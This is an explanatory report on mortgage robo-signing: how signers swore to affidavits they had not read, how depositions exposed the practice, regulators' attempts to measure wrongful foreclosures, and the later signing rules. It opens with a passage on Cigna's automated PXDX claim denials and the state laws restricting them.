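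Cigna expected only 5 percent of patients to appeal a PXDX denial. If one in ten of the 300,000 denials had been wrong and patients appealed those at the same rate, 28,500 of the 30,000 errors would have gone unchallenged. The savings also depended on skipping the review. In 2014, Cigna estimated that adding one type of nerve test to the list would lead to 17,800 denials a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. Former executives said that processing a denial in the usual way could cost a few hundred dollars, more than the denial would save.

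Patients sued Cigna over PXDX in federal court in California in July 2023. In March 2025, the judge dismissed some of their claims and let others proceed. State legislators have tried to specify what a doctor's review must involve. Since January 2025, California's Senate Bill 1120 has prohibited insurers from letting software deny care as medically unnecessary. A licensed professional must make the decision and consider the patient's clinical history and circumstances. Arizona's House Bill 2175, which took effect in July 2026, requires an insurer's medical director to review each such denial individually and exercise independent judgment.

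Both laws come closer to requiring a substantive review than a rule that requires only a doctor's signature. But state insurance laws generally do not apply to health plans that employers fund themselves, and neither law sets a minimum time per case or a maximum caseload. Cigna sent its doctors monthly scorecards showing how many PXDX cases they had cleared. Regulators could use similar records to find doctors who sign off on cases faster than anyone could read them.

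## How the practice was exposed, and why internal checks missed it

Outsiders had been reporting false foreclosure papers for about seven years when large servicers began to halt foreclosures in the autumn of 2010. One of the first was Nye Lavalle, who started investigating the mortgage industry after his family lost a home to foreclosure. According to a New York Times account quoted in Liddell and Liddell's *Robo Signers* (2013), Lavalle compiled a dossier on Fannie Mae in 2003, in which he reported that some of its servicers routinely filed false documents. He corresponded with the company's executives and lawyers for two years. Fannie Mae later hired a Washington law firm to investigate, and in May 2006 the firm delivered a confidential 147-page report that supported many of his findings.

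The Times found little evidence that Fannie Mae's management or board took serious action on the report, which did not become public until February 2012. Three years after receiving the report, Fannie Mae sued Nicolle Bradbury and relied on an affidavit from Jeffrey Stephan.

### The 2006 order against GMAC

GMAC received its own warning in the same month. Robert and Lillian Jackson were fighting a Florida foreclosure that began in 2004, and their lawyer, James Kowalski, questioned Margie Kwiatanowski, the GMAC employee who had signed the affidavits of debt. She had sworn that she had examined the relevant loan documents and that every allegation in the complaint was correct. But she testified in January 2006 that she had looked at a single page on a computer screen and had not read the complaint, the note, the mortgage or the payment history. She left signed affidavits in a folder for the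 notary.

Kowalski told her that the Jacksons' canceled checks showed GMAC had cashed their payments in January and February 2004, around the time of the alleged default. She replied that another unit, payment research, would handle that.

On May 1, 2006, Judge Bernard Nachman found that GMAC had submitted false testimony. He declined to dismiss the foreclosure but awarded the Jacksons their legal costs, which came to $8,135.55 according to Bloomberg's *GMAC Drew `False Testimony' Sanction Years Before Eviction Halt* (2010). He also ordered GMAC to confirm in writing that it had changed its procedures for this plaintiff's Florida loans. In June, GMAC's legal department directed signers to read and understand each document, check the facts independently and sign only in front of the notary.

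These were good rules, and Stephan later routinely broke all three. A GMAC lawyer certified that the company had sent the directive to lawyers in its business units, who were supposed to pass it on to the signers. He called the directive "a reaffirmation of existing procedures", although Kwiatanowski had just described very different ones. The judge received the document he had asked for, but his order did not require anyone to ask a signer a year later how she worked.

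According to Cox, Kwiatanowski became head of the document-signing department in 2008, and Stephan reported to her. In August 2010, GMAC's lawyers told a federal court in Maine that the Florida order had little relevance there because it covered only Florida loans. But the directive was meant for signers throughout the company.

Other courts came across similar practices. Later in May 2006, a New Jersey bankruptcy judge, Stern (2006), in *In re Jenny Rivera*, ruled against a law firm that had its clients sign certifications in advance, then attached them to summaries of borrowers' defaults that the signers never saw. An Alabama couple sued Wells Fargo in 2004, and Mahoney (2011), in *In re Brannan*, was still dealing with their claims about its affidavit practices seven years later. In 2008, a bankruptcy judge found that GMAC had sworn it was entitled to money held by the court when nobody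 owed it anything more. Mark, in *Order Discharging Order to Show Cause Subject to GMAC Mortgage’s Compliance*, wrote that he hoped the problem "was limited", but with only one case in front of him, he had no easy way to find out.

### From one transcript to a national halt

Christopher Immel, a lawyer for the homeowners in another Florida foreclosure, questioned Stephan on December 10, 2009. When Immel asked how many documents Stephan signed in a month, suggesting 100 or 500, Stephan estimated 10,000.

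The answer had little immediate effect. A lawyer for GMAC was in the room, but the company used different law firms in different places. In April 2010, another of its firms filed a Stephan affidavit in a federal case in Maine. GMAC later pointed out that nothing suggested its lawyers in that case had known about the Florida testimony. Stephan later estimated that he signed another 36,000 to 48,000 documents in the six months after Immel questioned him.

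Lawyers were getting similar answers from employees of other companies, and ProPublica collected several of the depositions. Erica Johnson-Seck of OneWest Bank testified in a Florida case that she spent "not more than 30 seconds" on each document and relied on LPS to check the information. John Kennerty of Wells Fargo testified in May 2010 that he checked only the dates.

Beth Ann Cottrell of Chase, also questioned that May, said she had no personal knowledge of the facts in the documents she signed but had "personal knowledge that my staff has personal knowledge". A manager can reasonably know that her employees are trained and use the right records without knowing the facts about a particular borrower. A court that accepted her oath would be relying on employees who had not sworn to those facts themselves.

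Thomas Cox, who had come out of retirement in 2008 to volunteer for Maine homeowners, found Stephan in a different way. According to the ABA Journal, he became suspicious when he came across several documents signed by the same GMAC employee. The journal's *Humble Maine Home, Ex-Lender Lawyer at Epicenter of Storm Over Defective Docs* adds that he picked Bradbury's file more or less at random and was following up on another lawyer's deposition of Stephan.

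Cox questioned Stephan on June 7, 2010. The transcript, which Mother Jones published as *Deposition of Jeffrey Stephan GMAC's Assignment Affidavit Slave*, begins with a dispute over who could use it. The company's lawyers had asked Cox to agree to use it only in the Bradbury case, and he had refused. He later sent copies to lawyers in other states at his own expense, and excerpts appeared on a Florida lawyer's blog.

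On June 25, GMAC and Fannie Mae asked the court to stop Cox from distributing the transcript, bar him from using it in his other GMAC cases and make him pay for their motion. They complained that its publication had embarrassed GMAC and its employees. In the order quoted in *GMAC acted in bad faith* (2010), Judge Powers replied that embarrassment over a company's practices was not enough to justify secrecy.

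GMAC told Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two government-controlled mortgage companies, about the false affidavits on August 25, more than 11 weeks after the deposition. On September 17, it announced a halt to evictions and sales of foreclosed homes in 23 states. Naked Capitalism's *GMAC Stops Foreclosures in 23 States* (2010) relayed a Bloomberg report about GMAC's memo to its agents, and the Washington Post reported on both Stephan depositions. Other servicers soon announced halts or reviews. By late October, the attorneys general of all 50 states had begun a joint investigation, and at least five federal investigations were under way.

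GMAC called the problem a "procedural error" in a statement quoted in National Mortgage Professional's *GMAC Apologizes for Actions of Robo-Signer*. It also told Bloomberg that an internal review had found the discrepancies "a few months ago". That would be around the time Cox questioned Stephan, so the deposition probably prompted the review.

### Why questioning the signer worked

The earlier checks, from GMAC's search for blank notary lines to the judge's reading of the file, all relied on the finished document, which contained almost no information about how it was produced.

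Immel and Cox asked Stephan what he did between receiving a document and handing it back, what he read, who had checked the figures and whether the notary was in the room. A lawyer could ask these questions without having access to the borrower's account or knowing whether the debt was correct. Stephan had to answer under oath from his own experience and could not refer a question to a colleague. If an answer was vague, the lawyer could ask again.

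Stephan also seems to have had little idea that his answers were damaging. He believed he was following company policy, so he had no obvious reason to hide what he did. Questioning works less well on someone who knows the practice is fraudulent. Lorraine Brown, for instance, lied to the FBI about the forgeries at DocX.

Careful reading can still expose some false documents. Harvard Law School's *Maine Supreme Court denies foreclosure when the lender filed fraudulent affidavits* summarizes a 2011 case in which the court noticed that a signer had sworn, before a mortgage assignment was recorded, that it was already on the public record. But this kind of reading catches only careless drafting, so an affidavit that its signer never read will pass if the law firm gets the dates right.

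When federal regulators examined 14 large servicers in late 2010, they too interviewed signers and notaries. An internal auditor could have done the same years earlier, and it need not have taken long, since the Florida deposition took an hour and a half.

### What the servicers' own controls missed

The regulators' review, published by the Federal Reserve in 2011, found weaknesses in both quality control and internal audit at all 14 servicers. Quality control means routine checks on the work, while internal audit is supposed to test whether those checks are effective and report the results outside the department. The servicers had carried out few audits of foreclosure work, and those few missed the basic problems.

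An effective audit might have helped most at Wells Fargo, where employees who had complained to their managers needed a way to reach someone outside those managers' control. The regulators found that, across the industry, information about foreclosure risks was not reaching boards and senior executives.

Because most servicers lacked a clear audit trail, it was more important for auditors to watch or question signers as they worked.

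**Outside firms.** The regulators found no evidence that any of the servicers had audited the signing operations of vendors such as DocX. Some servicers had no written contracts with the law firms that handled their foreclosures. Others exempted the firms from vendor supervision, and the servicers that did monitor them paid more attention to speed than to accuracy. Some law firms changed the format and content of affidavits without the servicer's knowledge.

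Many servicers chose a law firm because the loans' investors had already approved it, so they could assume that the investors had vetted the lawyers. The investors in turn relied on the servicers to report problems. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, among the largest of these investors, told the GAO that they expected servicers to do so and to follow the law. Fannie Mae had less excuse than the others because it had commissioned the 2006 report.

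Client visits to outside firms did not necessarily expose misconduct. Kelly Scott, a former legal assistant at the Law Offices of David J. Stern in Florida, testified that staff hid improperly processed files from clients who came to review the firm's work. The firm's lawyer denied any misconduct. DocX had also hidden its methods from visitors. Clients who announced their visits and looked at files chosen by a firm could learn little about its everyday work.

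### What regulators looked at instead

Federal bank regulators had the authority to examine foreclosure practices, and most of their manuals included instructions to assess how a bank ensured its foreclosures were legal. But regulators did not regularly look at individual foreclosure files, because they concentrated on whatever seemed most likely to threaten a bank's finances. Foreclosure seemed like a small risk. Servicers mostly handled loans that others owned, so a default cost them relatively little, and less than 1 percent of mortgages had been in foreclosure from 1979 to 2006.

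This was a sensible way to look for threats to a bank's solvency, but a false affidavit mainly threatened the borrower and the court. Regulators kept treating foreclosure work as low-risk after 2006, when foreclosures were rising quickly and servicers were under growing pressure to cut corners.

The GAO also blamed fragmented oversight. Among the 25 largest servicers, companies outside the federal bank regulators' reach handled about 6 percent of the loans. Nonbank subsidiaries of bank holding companies handled another 5.9 percent, and until recently the Federal Reserve had generally left these out of its examinations. But the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, was the main regulator for 78.3 percent of the loans. The OCC could have discovered robo-signing in much of the industry if it had looked, so lack of attention explains more of the failure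 than gaps in authority.

When agencies did look at foreclosures, they often checked whether servicers were fast enough. The Federal Reserve's manual suggested sampling loans to see if foreclosure had started on time. The Federal Housing Administration, the part of HUD that insures mortgages, had rules on when servicers must begin and finish a foreclosure. The regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac reviewed how the two companies held servicers to their timelines. A servicer could do well on all of these measures even if its signers never read the documents they signed.

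Government ownership did not lead to closer scrutiny either. The US Treasury held 56.3 percent of Ally, GMAC's parent company, when the scandal broke, but its reviews of servicers covered the federal loan modification program, not foreclosures.

### Who could have noticed

Several signs of robo-signing were available before 2010, but they were scattered among people who rarely compared notes.

| Signal | Who could see it | What it took to notice |
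|---|---|---|
| One person signs hundreds of documents a day | Managers and auditors with access to production, shipping or notary records | Dividing the number of documents by the hours worked |
| One name appears in different handwriting or as an officer of many banks | County land registries and anyone searching their records | Comparing documents from many cases |
| Staff complain about the workload or about swearing to facts they don't know | Supervisors and upper management | Taking the complaints seriously |
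| The signature and the notary's certificate have different dates | Judges, opposing lawyers and registry staff | Reading both dates |
| A court finds that an affidavit was false | The servicer's legal department and its outside lawyers | Asking whether other signers work the same way |
| Servicers lose most of the motions that borrowers oppose | Servicers and their law firms | Counting the results across cases |

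The first signal was the strongest because managers could act on the arithmetic without accusing anyone of lying. Outsiders had a harder time detecting the problem. A judge might see a few of Stephan's affidavits in a month and not learn that he had signed thousands of other documents. A search of public land records exposed the Linda Green forgeries, but it would not have shown whether Stephan read what he signed.

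A mismatch between the signing date and the notary's date suggested a problem but was easy to explain away. In the Florida case, Stephan first read the date on a mortgage assignment he had signed as March 5, 2009. He changed his answer to March 3 because the notary had dated her certificate March 4. The certificate stated that he had appeared before her that day.

The last signal had little effect because servicers rarely faced opposition. Cox estimated that courts denied more than 75 percent of the summary judgment motions opposed by his project's volunteers and the legal aid group they worked with. He also wrote that fewer than 6 percent of Maine homeowners who needed a lawyer could get one. At those rates, a servicer pursuing 1,000 foreclosures would lose about 45 motions and face no opposition in 940 cases. It could lose most of its contested motions and still have little financial reason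 to prepare them better.

### Luck or a dependable check?

Robo-signing can seem to have come to light by accident. Cox picked a file from a legal aid office, and his client had fallen behind on a small loan. He worked for free, and a lawyer who needed to be paid could hardly have justified the time. He had also spent years preparing the same kind of motion for banks, and a lawyer with less experience might have accepted the affidavit. If he had agreed to keep the transcript within the Bradbury case, lawyers in other states could not have used it.

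But others also discovered the practice. Kowalski had heard similar testimony from GMAC in 2006, and Immel heard it in 2009. Lawyers in Florida and Washington State got similar admissions from employees of OneWest, Chase and Wells Fargo. With so many signers working this way, almost any lawyer who questioned one carefully was likely to find out, though chance played a larger part in when the country learned about it.

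A servicer could often keep a discovery from spreading by giving up the case in which it arose. In January 2010, Chase admitted to a New York bankruptcy court that it had filed inaccurate papers transferring a loan it had never owned. According to Cox, Chase then made the same kind of claim in a Maine foreclosure and withdrew its motion when he confronted it. Linda Tirelli, a New York lawyer whose timeline Cox gave to Congress, described an earlier Chase case that ended in a settlement, including $50,000 for the borrower's legal fees. Such an outcome can be very good for the borrower but leave the next court unaware of the problem.

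Contested cases are a fairly dependable way to expose a widespread practice eventually, but they protect very few of the people it affects in the meantime. According to ProPublica, homeowners contested only about 4 percent of the more than 4,000 foreclosures GMAC had handled in New Jersey. At that rate, if one contested case in 1,000 led a lawyer to depose the signer, there would be one such deposition for every 25,000 foreclosures. A servicer that started 5,000 foreclosures a month would face one about every five months, so it could not expect to keep its methods secret for long. But the chance that a lawyer would depose the signer in any one borrower's case would be close to zero.

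The long delay after 2006 was avoidable. Judge Nachman had already identified the false oaths, the unread records and the absent notary. If he had ordered GMAC a year later to produce a signer for questioning, he would have had a good chance of learning, well before Stephan took over the signing team, that the company was ignoring its own directive.

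## How many foreclosures were wrong

Questioning a signer could show that nobody had read an affidavit, but not whether the affidavit was false. Federal agencies spent the next few years trying to find out how many errors had been made. They found very few foreclosed borrowers who had kept up with their payments, several thousand who had lost their homes even though the sale should have been stopped for another reason, and a great many small mistakes in fees and interest. They never produced a reliable national error rate.

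### The regulators' sample of 2,800 files

In late 2010, the Federal Reserve and three other regulators examined 14 large servicers and read about 2,800 foreclosure files. Examiners picked some files because the borrower had complained or because the home was in an area with many foreclosures, and used their own judgment for the rest. This non-random selection was a sensible way to look for problems, but the regulators acknowledged that they could not use it to reliably estimate how many foreclosures should not have gone ahead.

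The borrowers in the sample were seriously behind on their payments, and the servicers generally held the original loan documents. But examiners found a small number of sales that the servicer should have stopped. Some of these borrowers were covered by the Servicemembers Civil Relief Act, which restricts foreclosures on active-duty members of the military. Others had filed for bankruptcy shortly before the foreclosure or had been approved for a trial loan modification. As in the Bradbury case, a signer who looked beyond the balances might have caught some of these problems.

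Examiners also compared the amounts in the affidavits with the servicers' records. At some servicers the figures did not match, typically by less than $500, and nearly half of the differences were against the borrower. That pattern suggests carelessness more than deliberate overcharging, although the errors still hurt borrowers whose debts were overstated. The regulators did not publish the share of affidavits with a mismatch, saying only that the rate at some servicers raised significant concerns.

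The examiners did not fully analyze the payment histories, which was the biggest gap in their review. They could have missed a misapplied payment or an unreasonable fee from before the default. They could also have missed a conversation that nobody wrote down, such as an employee telling a borrower to fall behind to qualify for a loan modification.

This review might well have classed the Taylors as ordinary defaulters, because their payment status did not show their dispute with HSBC over flood insurance.

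### Affidavits with the wrong amount

Auditors from the HUD Office of Inspector General asked Chase to document the debt in 36 affidavits. The bank could do so for only four. Three of those four were inaccurate because the late charges and accumulated interest did not match the servicing system. A Chase executive told the auditors he did not know why.

Chase's software had overwritten the account histories for 32 of the 36 affidavits when it applied insurance claim payments, so their principal and interest records showed zeros. Those affidavits may have been accurate when signed, so the result does not show that 35 of the 36 were false. Chase also said that the amounts had matched when it rechecked a selection of affidavits for the OCC, the regulator of national banks, but all of those were less than six months old. The remaining four of the 36 are far too few to estimate an error rate. The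 32 zeroed records are a more serious finding, because Chase could no longer show how it had calculated debts it had sworn to.

At Bank of America, the HUD Office of Inspector General found only seven affidavits in its sample that stated the amount owed. The principal was correct in all seven, but the auditors found interest errors of $16 to $470. The bank had no consistent way of calculating daily interest. It used a 360-day year in three cases, a 365-day year in two, and both in different versions of the same document in another. The auditors could not work out the method used in the seventh.

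On a $200,000 balance at 6 percent, calculating daily interest with a 360-day year instead of a 365-day year adds about 46 cents a day, or $205 over 450 days. A signer who read one affidavit at a time would have had little chance of noticing the inconsistency, which becomes obvious only when someone compares several.

On October 18, 2010, Bank of America announced that it had finished reviewing its foreclosures in states where foreclosures go through the courts, and had found no problems. It also said it would resubmit 102,000 affidavits in cases that had not yet reached judgment. Both statements can be true if "no problems" meant that the borrowers really had defaulted. But the bank is very unlikely to have decided to replace the affidavits if it thought courts could rely on them.

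### The Independent Foreclosure Review

The regulators then ordered a much larger study. From April 2011, they required servicers to hire outside consultants to find borrowers harmed financially by errors in foreclosures during 2009 and 2010. The orders eventually covered 16 servicers and more than four million borrowers.

Consultants had to check whether the servicer could prove ownership of the loan, followed state and federal law, charged only permissible fees and handled requests for loan modifications properly. Borrowers could ask for a review of their own case. The consultants also read every file in a few high-risk categories, such as completed foreclosures on borrowers in bankruptcy, and sampled files from other categories.

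GAO's *Foreclosure Review* (2013) describes how laborious the file reviews were. A file could run to more than 2,000 pages. One consultant used 16,000 test questions, and some reviewers spent up to 50 hours on a full review. Stephan could have signed 2,500 documents in 50 hours, at 72 seconds each.

By August 2012, the consultants' work had cost the servicers $1.7 billion. GAO's *Foreclosure Review* (2014) reports that the consultants expected to need at least another $2 billion, and that the OCC thought the work would take one or two more years. The OCC estimated that harmed borrowers would receive about $1.2 billion in total, less than the consultants had already cost.

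In January 2013, the regulators began replacing the reviews with payments. Fifteen of the 16 servicers eventually agreed to pay $3.9 billion in cash to about 4.4 million borrowers, an average of just under $900 each, and to provide another $6 billion in help such as loan modifications. The other servicer, OneWest, continued its review.

Most of the servicers sorted borrowers into payment categories using data in their own computer systems, generally without anyone reading the files. Payments ranged from $300 to $125,000. The largest were for people who had lost their homes even though they weren't in default or had legal protection as members of the military. Even in this simpler process, the company that issued the payments at first sent about 96,000 checks for too little money.

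GAO criticized the regulators for not testing the assumptions behind the deal, then tested them itself and found the total generally reasonable. Even at the highest error rate any of these servicers had reported, compensation would have been about $3.7 billion. Borrowers as a group therefore probably received at least as much as they would have under the original plan, and received it sooner. But someone who lost a home through an error that didn't appear in the servicer's data could receive only a few hundred dollars and never learn about the error.

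### Complaints about independence

The servicers also proposed the consultants who would judge them. Regulators reviewed each candidate's independence, approved the contracts and assigned examiners to oversee the work. In May 2012, the OCC dismissed one consultant over concerns about its independence. The oversight therefore had some effect, but at least one unsuitable firm had passed the initial screening.

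According to the Treasury inspector general's later report, *Improvement Needed in OCC's Oversight of Foreclosure Related Consent Orders*, the OCC had not comprehensively tested individual reviews to see whether the consultants were working objectively and consistently. It relied heavily on meetings, visits and weekly progress reports, which were useful for answering questions but a poor substitute for reviewing finished files again.

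National Mortgage News' *Five Takeaways from GAO's Tough Criticism of Independent Foreclosure Reviews* notes that GAO blamed the regulators more than the consultants. GAO's 2013 audit found weaknesses that could have distorted the results even if every consultant had been fair. The most important weakness was in the sampling. Regulators asked for 95 percent confidence and a margin of 3 percentage points but did not tell consultants what error rate to expect. Eight of the 14 sampling plans used an expected rate of zero, three used 3 percent and three used 10 percent.

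Assuming an error rate of zero leads to a sample of about 100 files. If 3 percent of the files in a category contained errors, the chance of drawing 100 clean files would be a little under 5 percent. A clean sample is therefore good evidence that the error rate is below 3 percent, but weak evidence that nobody was harmed. If one file in 1,000 contained a serious error, a sample of 100 would include no such file about nine times out of ten, yet there would be 100 victims in a category of 100,000 loans.

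The consultants also reacted differently to the errors they found. One planned to investigate a category further after a single error, and another only after five, so four identical mistakes would have led to further checking at one servicer but not at the other.

Regulators replied that servicers had different loans and computer systems, so a single plan would not have worked for all of them. They also said the samples were meant to find as many harmed borrowers as possible, not to calculate error rates. GAO thought it feasible to design samples that did both. The regulators' explanation is reasonable up to a point, but it means nobody should have treated the resulting percentages as error rates for the whole industry.

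### What the error rates are worth

When the regulators negotiated the payments, consultants had finished reviewing 103,820 files, or 14 percent of those they planned to review. According to the OCC's *Foreclosure-Related Consent Orders Status Report* (2014), 8.9 percent of the finished files contained an error, and 4.5 percent contained one that entitled the borrower to compensation. In an earlier count, which the OCC had used in the negotiations, the share with errors that entitled the borrower to compensation was 6.5 percent.

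After GAO's criticism, Maxine Waters, the senior Democrat on the House Financial Services Committee, called on the OCC to retract its error rates. She said in a statement quoted by National Mortgage News that the projected rates "had little bearing in fact". Her criticism was reasonable, because the average depends heavily on which files the consultants happened to finish.

Chase supplied 59 percent of the finished files. Most of these were bankruptcy cases with no error, and Chase's overall rate of compensable errors was 0.6 percent. Excluding Chase raises the average rate from 4.5 to about 10 percent. PNC was at the other extreme, with 23.9 percent. In the news article *G.A.O. Report Sees Deeper Bank Flaws in Foreclosures*, a person briefed on the review objected that it was difficult to extrapolate from one of the smaller banks. This is true, but Chase's bankruptcy files are no better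 a guide to the rest of the industry.

The unfinished files create even more uncertainty. Consultants had completed an initial review of another 158,050 files and were waiting for documents from the servicer or for a quality check. They had provisionally marked 131,175 of these, or 83 percent, as showing financial injury. The table shows how much the overall rate depends on how many of those findings would have been confirmed.

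| Share of provisional findings that held up | Files with financial injury, out of all 261,870 |
|---|---|
| None | 1.8% |
| One in ten | 6.8% |
| Half | 26.8% |
| All | 51.9% |

The last row is very unlikely. About 73,000 of the provisional findings concerned bankruptcy and, judging by most of Chase's finished files, further review often cleared such cases. But clean files are generally quicker to finish than complicated ones, so the 4.5 percent figure may well be too low even for the files the consultants had opened.

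The reviews at EverBank and OneWest provide better evidence because they got much further. EverBank's consultant had finished its initial samples and all the reviews that borrowers requested before the bank agreed to payments in August 2013. OneWest's review was nearly done by February 2014.

| | EverBank | OneWest |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible borrowers | 32,574 | 192,199 |
| Borrowers due compensation for an error | 7,185 (22%) | 10,781 (5.6%) |
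| Borrowers with something other than a "general" error, a category made up largely of fee mistakes | 193 (0.6%) | 234 (0.1%) |
| Borrowers who were not in default | 5 | 23 |

At OneWest, the general errors came to about $340 per borrower, while the 23 borrowers who were not in default were due an average of almost $32,000. A single error rate counts both kinds of error together, so it mostly measures how often servicers got a fee wrong.

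### Valid debts or unmeasured harm?

The banks' defenders described robo-signing as defective paperwork on valid debts. If "valid" means only that the borrower had fallen behind, strong evidence supports that description. In the 103,820 finished files, consultants confirmed two cases in which the borrower was not in default. At EverBank and OneWest together, the rate of such cases was about one in 8,000. When 11 other servicers sorted nearly four million borrowers for the largest payment fund, they classified 679 as not in default, or about one in 5,800. The OCC also noted that very few of the technical errors it knew of invalidated a foreclosure.

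However, these figures largely depend on the servicers' own records. If a servicer never recorded a payment, the borrower looks delinquent to a consultant, just as they did to the signer. Borrowers who requested a review could point out such mistakes, but consultants had finished fewer than 4 percent of the 426,712 requested files when most of the reviews ended.

Default is also only one of the conditions for a lawful foreclosure. In the same payment fund, servicers placed 9,416 borrowers in categories where they had completed a foreclosure that something should normally have stopped:

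- 5,838 had the protection of federal bankruptcy law.
- 2,443 were keeping to a forbearance plan or trial modification, or had made the three trial payments that should have led to a permanent one.
- 1,082 were eligible for military protection.
- 53 were not in default.

Together they made up about 0.6 percent of the roughly 1.6 million completed foreclosures in the fund. This is only a rough count of wrongful foreclosures. Some of these sales may have been lawful, because the categories describe potential harm, and the servicers could not sort borrowers by mistakes that their systems had never recorded. But the servicers had good reason not to exaggerate, since these categories required some of the largest payments.

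The defense therefore holds for most borrowers, but it doesn't work as a general excuse. Servicers seem to have rarely foreclosed on people who weren't behind on payments, but they probably carried out thousands of foreclosures that they should have stopped for other reasons. The share of affidavits that gave a wrong amount is still unknown.

Careful signers would not have prevented all of this harm. They could have questioned a fee, or noticed a bankruptcy or trial modification if the account showed one. But they would have had no obvious reason to revisit a refusal to modify a loan, and wrongful refusals made up 9.1 percent of the harmful errors that consultants confirmed.

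### How a low error rate keeps an empty review going

Signing files without reviewing them can look harmless when nearly every file is correct. Suppose a servicer completes 10,000 foreclosures a month and should have stopped one in 200 of them, slightly less than the rate in the payment fund. Borrowers contest 4 percent of the foreclosures, the share ProPublica reported for GMAC in New Jersey. Each wrongful case they contest costs the servicer $8,000, roughly what GMAC had to pay toward the Jacksons' legal costs in 2006. Signers earn $25 an hour and need 15 minutes to review a file.

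| Each month | |
|---|---|
| Completed foreclosures | 10,000 |
| Foreclosures the servicer should have stopped | 50 |
| Wrongful foreclosures that borrowers contest | 2 |
| Cost of those two cases to the servicer | $16,000 |
| Cost of reviewing every file | $62,500 |

The review costs the servicer almost four times as much as the errors do. If the review caught 80 percent of the errors, it would prevent 40 wrongful foreclosures at about $1,560 each, a small expense compared with the loss of a home. But the servicer pays for the review, and borrowers bear nearly all the losses if it isn't done.

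The errors are also hard to see from inside the company. A manager who pulls 20 files at random has about a 90% chance of finding nothing wrong. A signer who reads 32 files a day will find a bad one about every six working days, and might reasonably start to wonder whether the reading is worthwhile. Over a year, 600 borrowers lose their homes in foreclosures that the servicer should have stopped, and 576 of them never contest the foreclosure.

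## The new rules for signing, and whether they held

An instruction to read every file was unlikely to last if reading cost a servicer more than the errors did. GMAC had issued such an instruction in 2006, and its signers ignored it. Over the next decade, banks, courts and regulators tried stronger remedies.

| Remedy | What it changed in the signing | Who checked |
|---|---|---|
| Chase's signing tables, September 2009 | The signer and the notary sat together | Chase |
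| Wells Fargo's retraining, October 2010 | Signers had to verify the data and sign in front of a notary | Wells Fargo |
| New York's court rule, October 2010 | The lender's lawyer had to consult a named employee and vouch for the papers | Judges |
| Federal orders against 14 servicers, April 2011 | Servicers had to write plans for accurate affidavits | Bank regulators |
| The $25 billion settlement, 2012 | Signers had to review the records and have reasonable time to do it | An independent monitor |
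| Federal servicing rules, January 2014 | Servicers needed policies for accurate foreclosure filings | The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) |

### Early fixes at Chase and Wells Fargo

Before September 2009, a Chase employee collected signed affidavits in folders and passed them on for notarization. Chase then began seating supervisors and notaries at the same table so that the notary could see each person sign. But the HUD Office of Inspector General found that the supervisors still didn't verify the amounts.

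The table restored the notary's check on who was signing, but it didn't make the affidavit more accurate. It may even have made a false affidavit harder to challenge, since a lawyer who questioned the signer would now hear that the notary had been present.

Some Wells Fargo notaries told auditors that they had let colleagues use their stamps or had notarized documents nobody had signed. The training that began in October 2010 covered procedures for both verifying the data and witnessing the signature.

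The HUD Office of Inspector General still had doubts, because the same people were signing and the auditors thought some of them might not be qualified. The signers also checked certain figures against a compilation on a computer screen, when they should have used the bank's underlying books and records.

Suppose an affidavit claims $1,453 for insurance and taxes that the servicer paid on the borrower's behalf. A signer who finds the same total on the screen has ruled out a typing error. The signer would have to check the individual entries to see that $540 of it was for flood insurance the borrower disputed, as the Taylors did with HSBC. The new procedure was therefore better than no check, but it was close to what Stephan said he had already been doing at GMAC.

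### The orders of April 2011

Federal bank regulators issued orders against 14 large servicers in April 2011, after examining their foreclosure work. Each servicer had to submit a plan to ensure that its sworn statements were accurate, were based on personal knowledge or a review of its records, and were notarized as state law required. The plans also had to cover staffing and the supervision of law firms and vendors. The orders also set up the Independent Foreclosure Review.

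A separate order required LPS, the parent company of DocX, to hire a consultant to review the documents LPS had signed from 2008 to 2010. In January 2017, regulators fined LPS's successor, ServiceLink, $65 million over LPS's conduct.

The orders against the servicers initially carried no fines, and compliance was slow. The OCC did not restrict the business of six banks that had not fully met its requirements until June 2015, more than four years later, according to American Banker's *Ocwen Fails Four Servicing Tests but Makes Progress*. Wells Fargo and HSBC could not acquire new servicing rights or enter new servicing contracts. The infractions included failing to respond to requests for loan modifications. A ban on new business probably worries a large servicer more than a modest fine does.

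### What the 2012 settlement required of signers

The $25 billion settlement announced in February 2012 covered Bank of America, Chase, Citi, Wells Fargo and GMAC's parent, Ally. The companies were to provide more than $20 billion of it as help for borrowers, such as reductions in what they owed, according to *A Summary of the Foreclosure and Claims Process Reviews* (Anderson, 2012). The rest included payments to governments and to people who had lost their homes.

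The agreement also contained detailed rules for signing. Joseph Smith, a former state banking regulator, monitored compliance. *Monitor's Report Updating the Status of the Potential Violations* (Smith, 2015) includes the terms that applied to GMAC's loans. The table matches the main rules with the practices they addressed.

| Rule | Earlier practice |
|---|---|
| Signers must review reliable evidence of the default and the right to foreclose | Stephan compared a few figures |
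| If one signer lacks knowledge of some facts, the servicer must use separate affidavits | Stephan swore to notices and exhibits he had not seen |
| Servicers must have enough employees and give them reasonable time to verify documents | Wells Fargo suggested 30 minutes for a day's affidavits |
| Servicers may not pay employees or vendors in ways that encourage haste | DocX paid temporary workers to sign at least 350 documents an hour |
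| Servicers must train signers, who must certify that they received the training | Stephan had three days beside a colleague and no manual |
| Affidavits must state the signer's real title | Wells Fargo made former cashiers "vice president of loan documentation" |
| Signers must sign by hand and date their signatures, with no blanks left to fill in | Notaries completed documents a day or more later |
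| Servicers must keep records of what each of their notaries notarized | Chase's notaries failed to keep required records |

The settlement required notarization to comply with state law. It did not explicitly require the signer to appear before the notary, but complying with state law should have had much the same effect, because every state requires the notary to verify the signer's identity personally.

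The staffing rule mattered most because it addressed the main cause of robo-signing. The ban on volume-based pay probably mattered less, since Stephan and the fastest signers at Bank of America were apparently not paid that way.

Some rules covered more than affidavits. In nonjudicial states, servicers had to review reliable evidence of the default before they referred a loan to foreclosure. In every state, they had to give borrowers a statement of the facts at least 14 days before the referral, and borrowers could then request their recent payment history. A borrower who compared that history with a bank statement might find a payment the servicer had never recorded.

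The settlement offered less to borrowers whose cases were further along. A servicer that had filed a defective affidavit had to replace it if the court had not yet ruled. If the court had ruled but the home had not been sold, the servicer generally only had to notify the borrower in writing. The rule on replacing affidavits did not cover homes that had already been sold.

### How the monitor tested compliance

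Each servicer set up an internal review group that was supposed to be independent of its mortgage operations. Every quarter, the group drew and tested samples of loans, and accounting firms working for Smith then retested some of the files. *Original Servicers' Final Compliance Update* (Smith, 2016) lists 33 tests, known as metrics. The settlement contained 29 of them, and Smith negotiated the other four.

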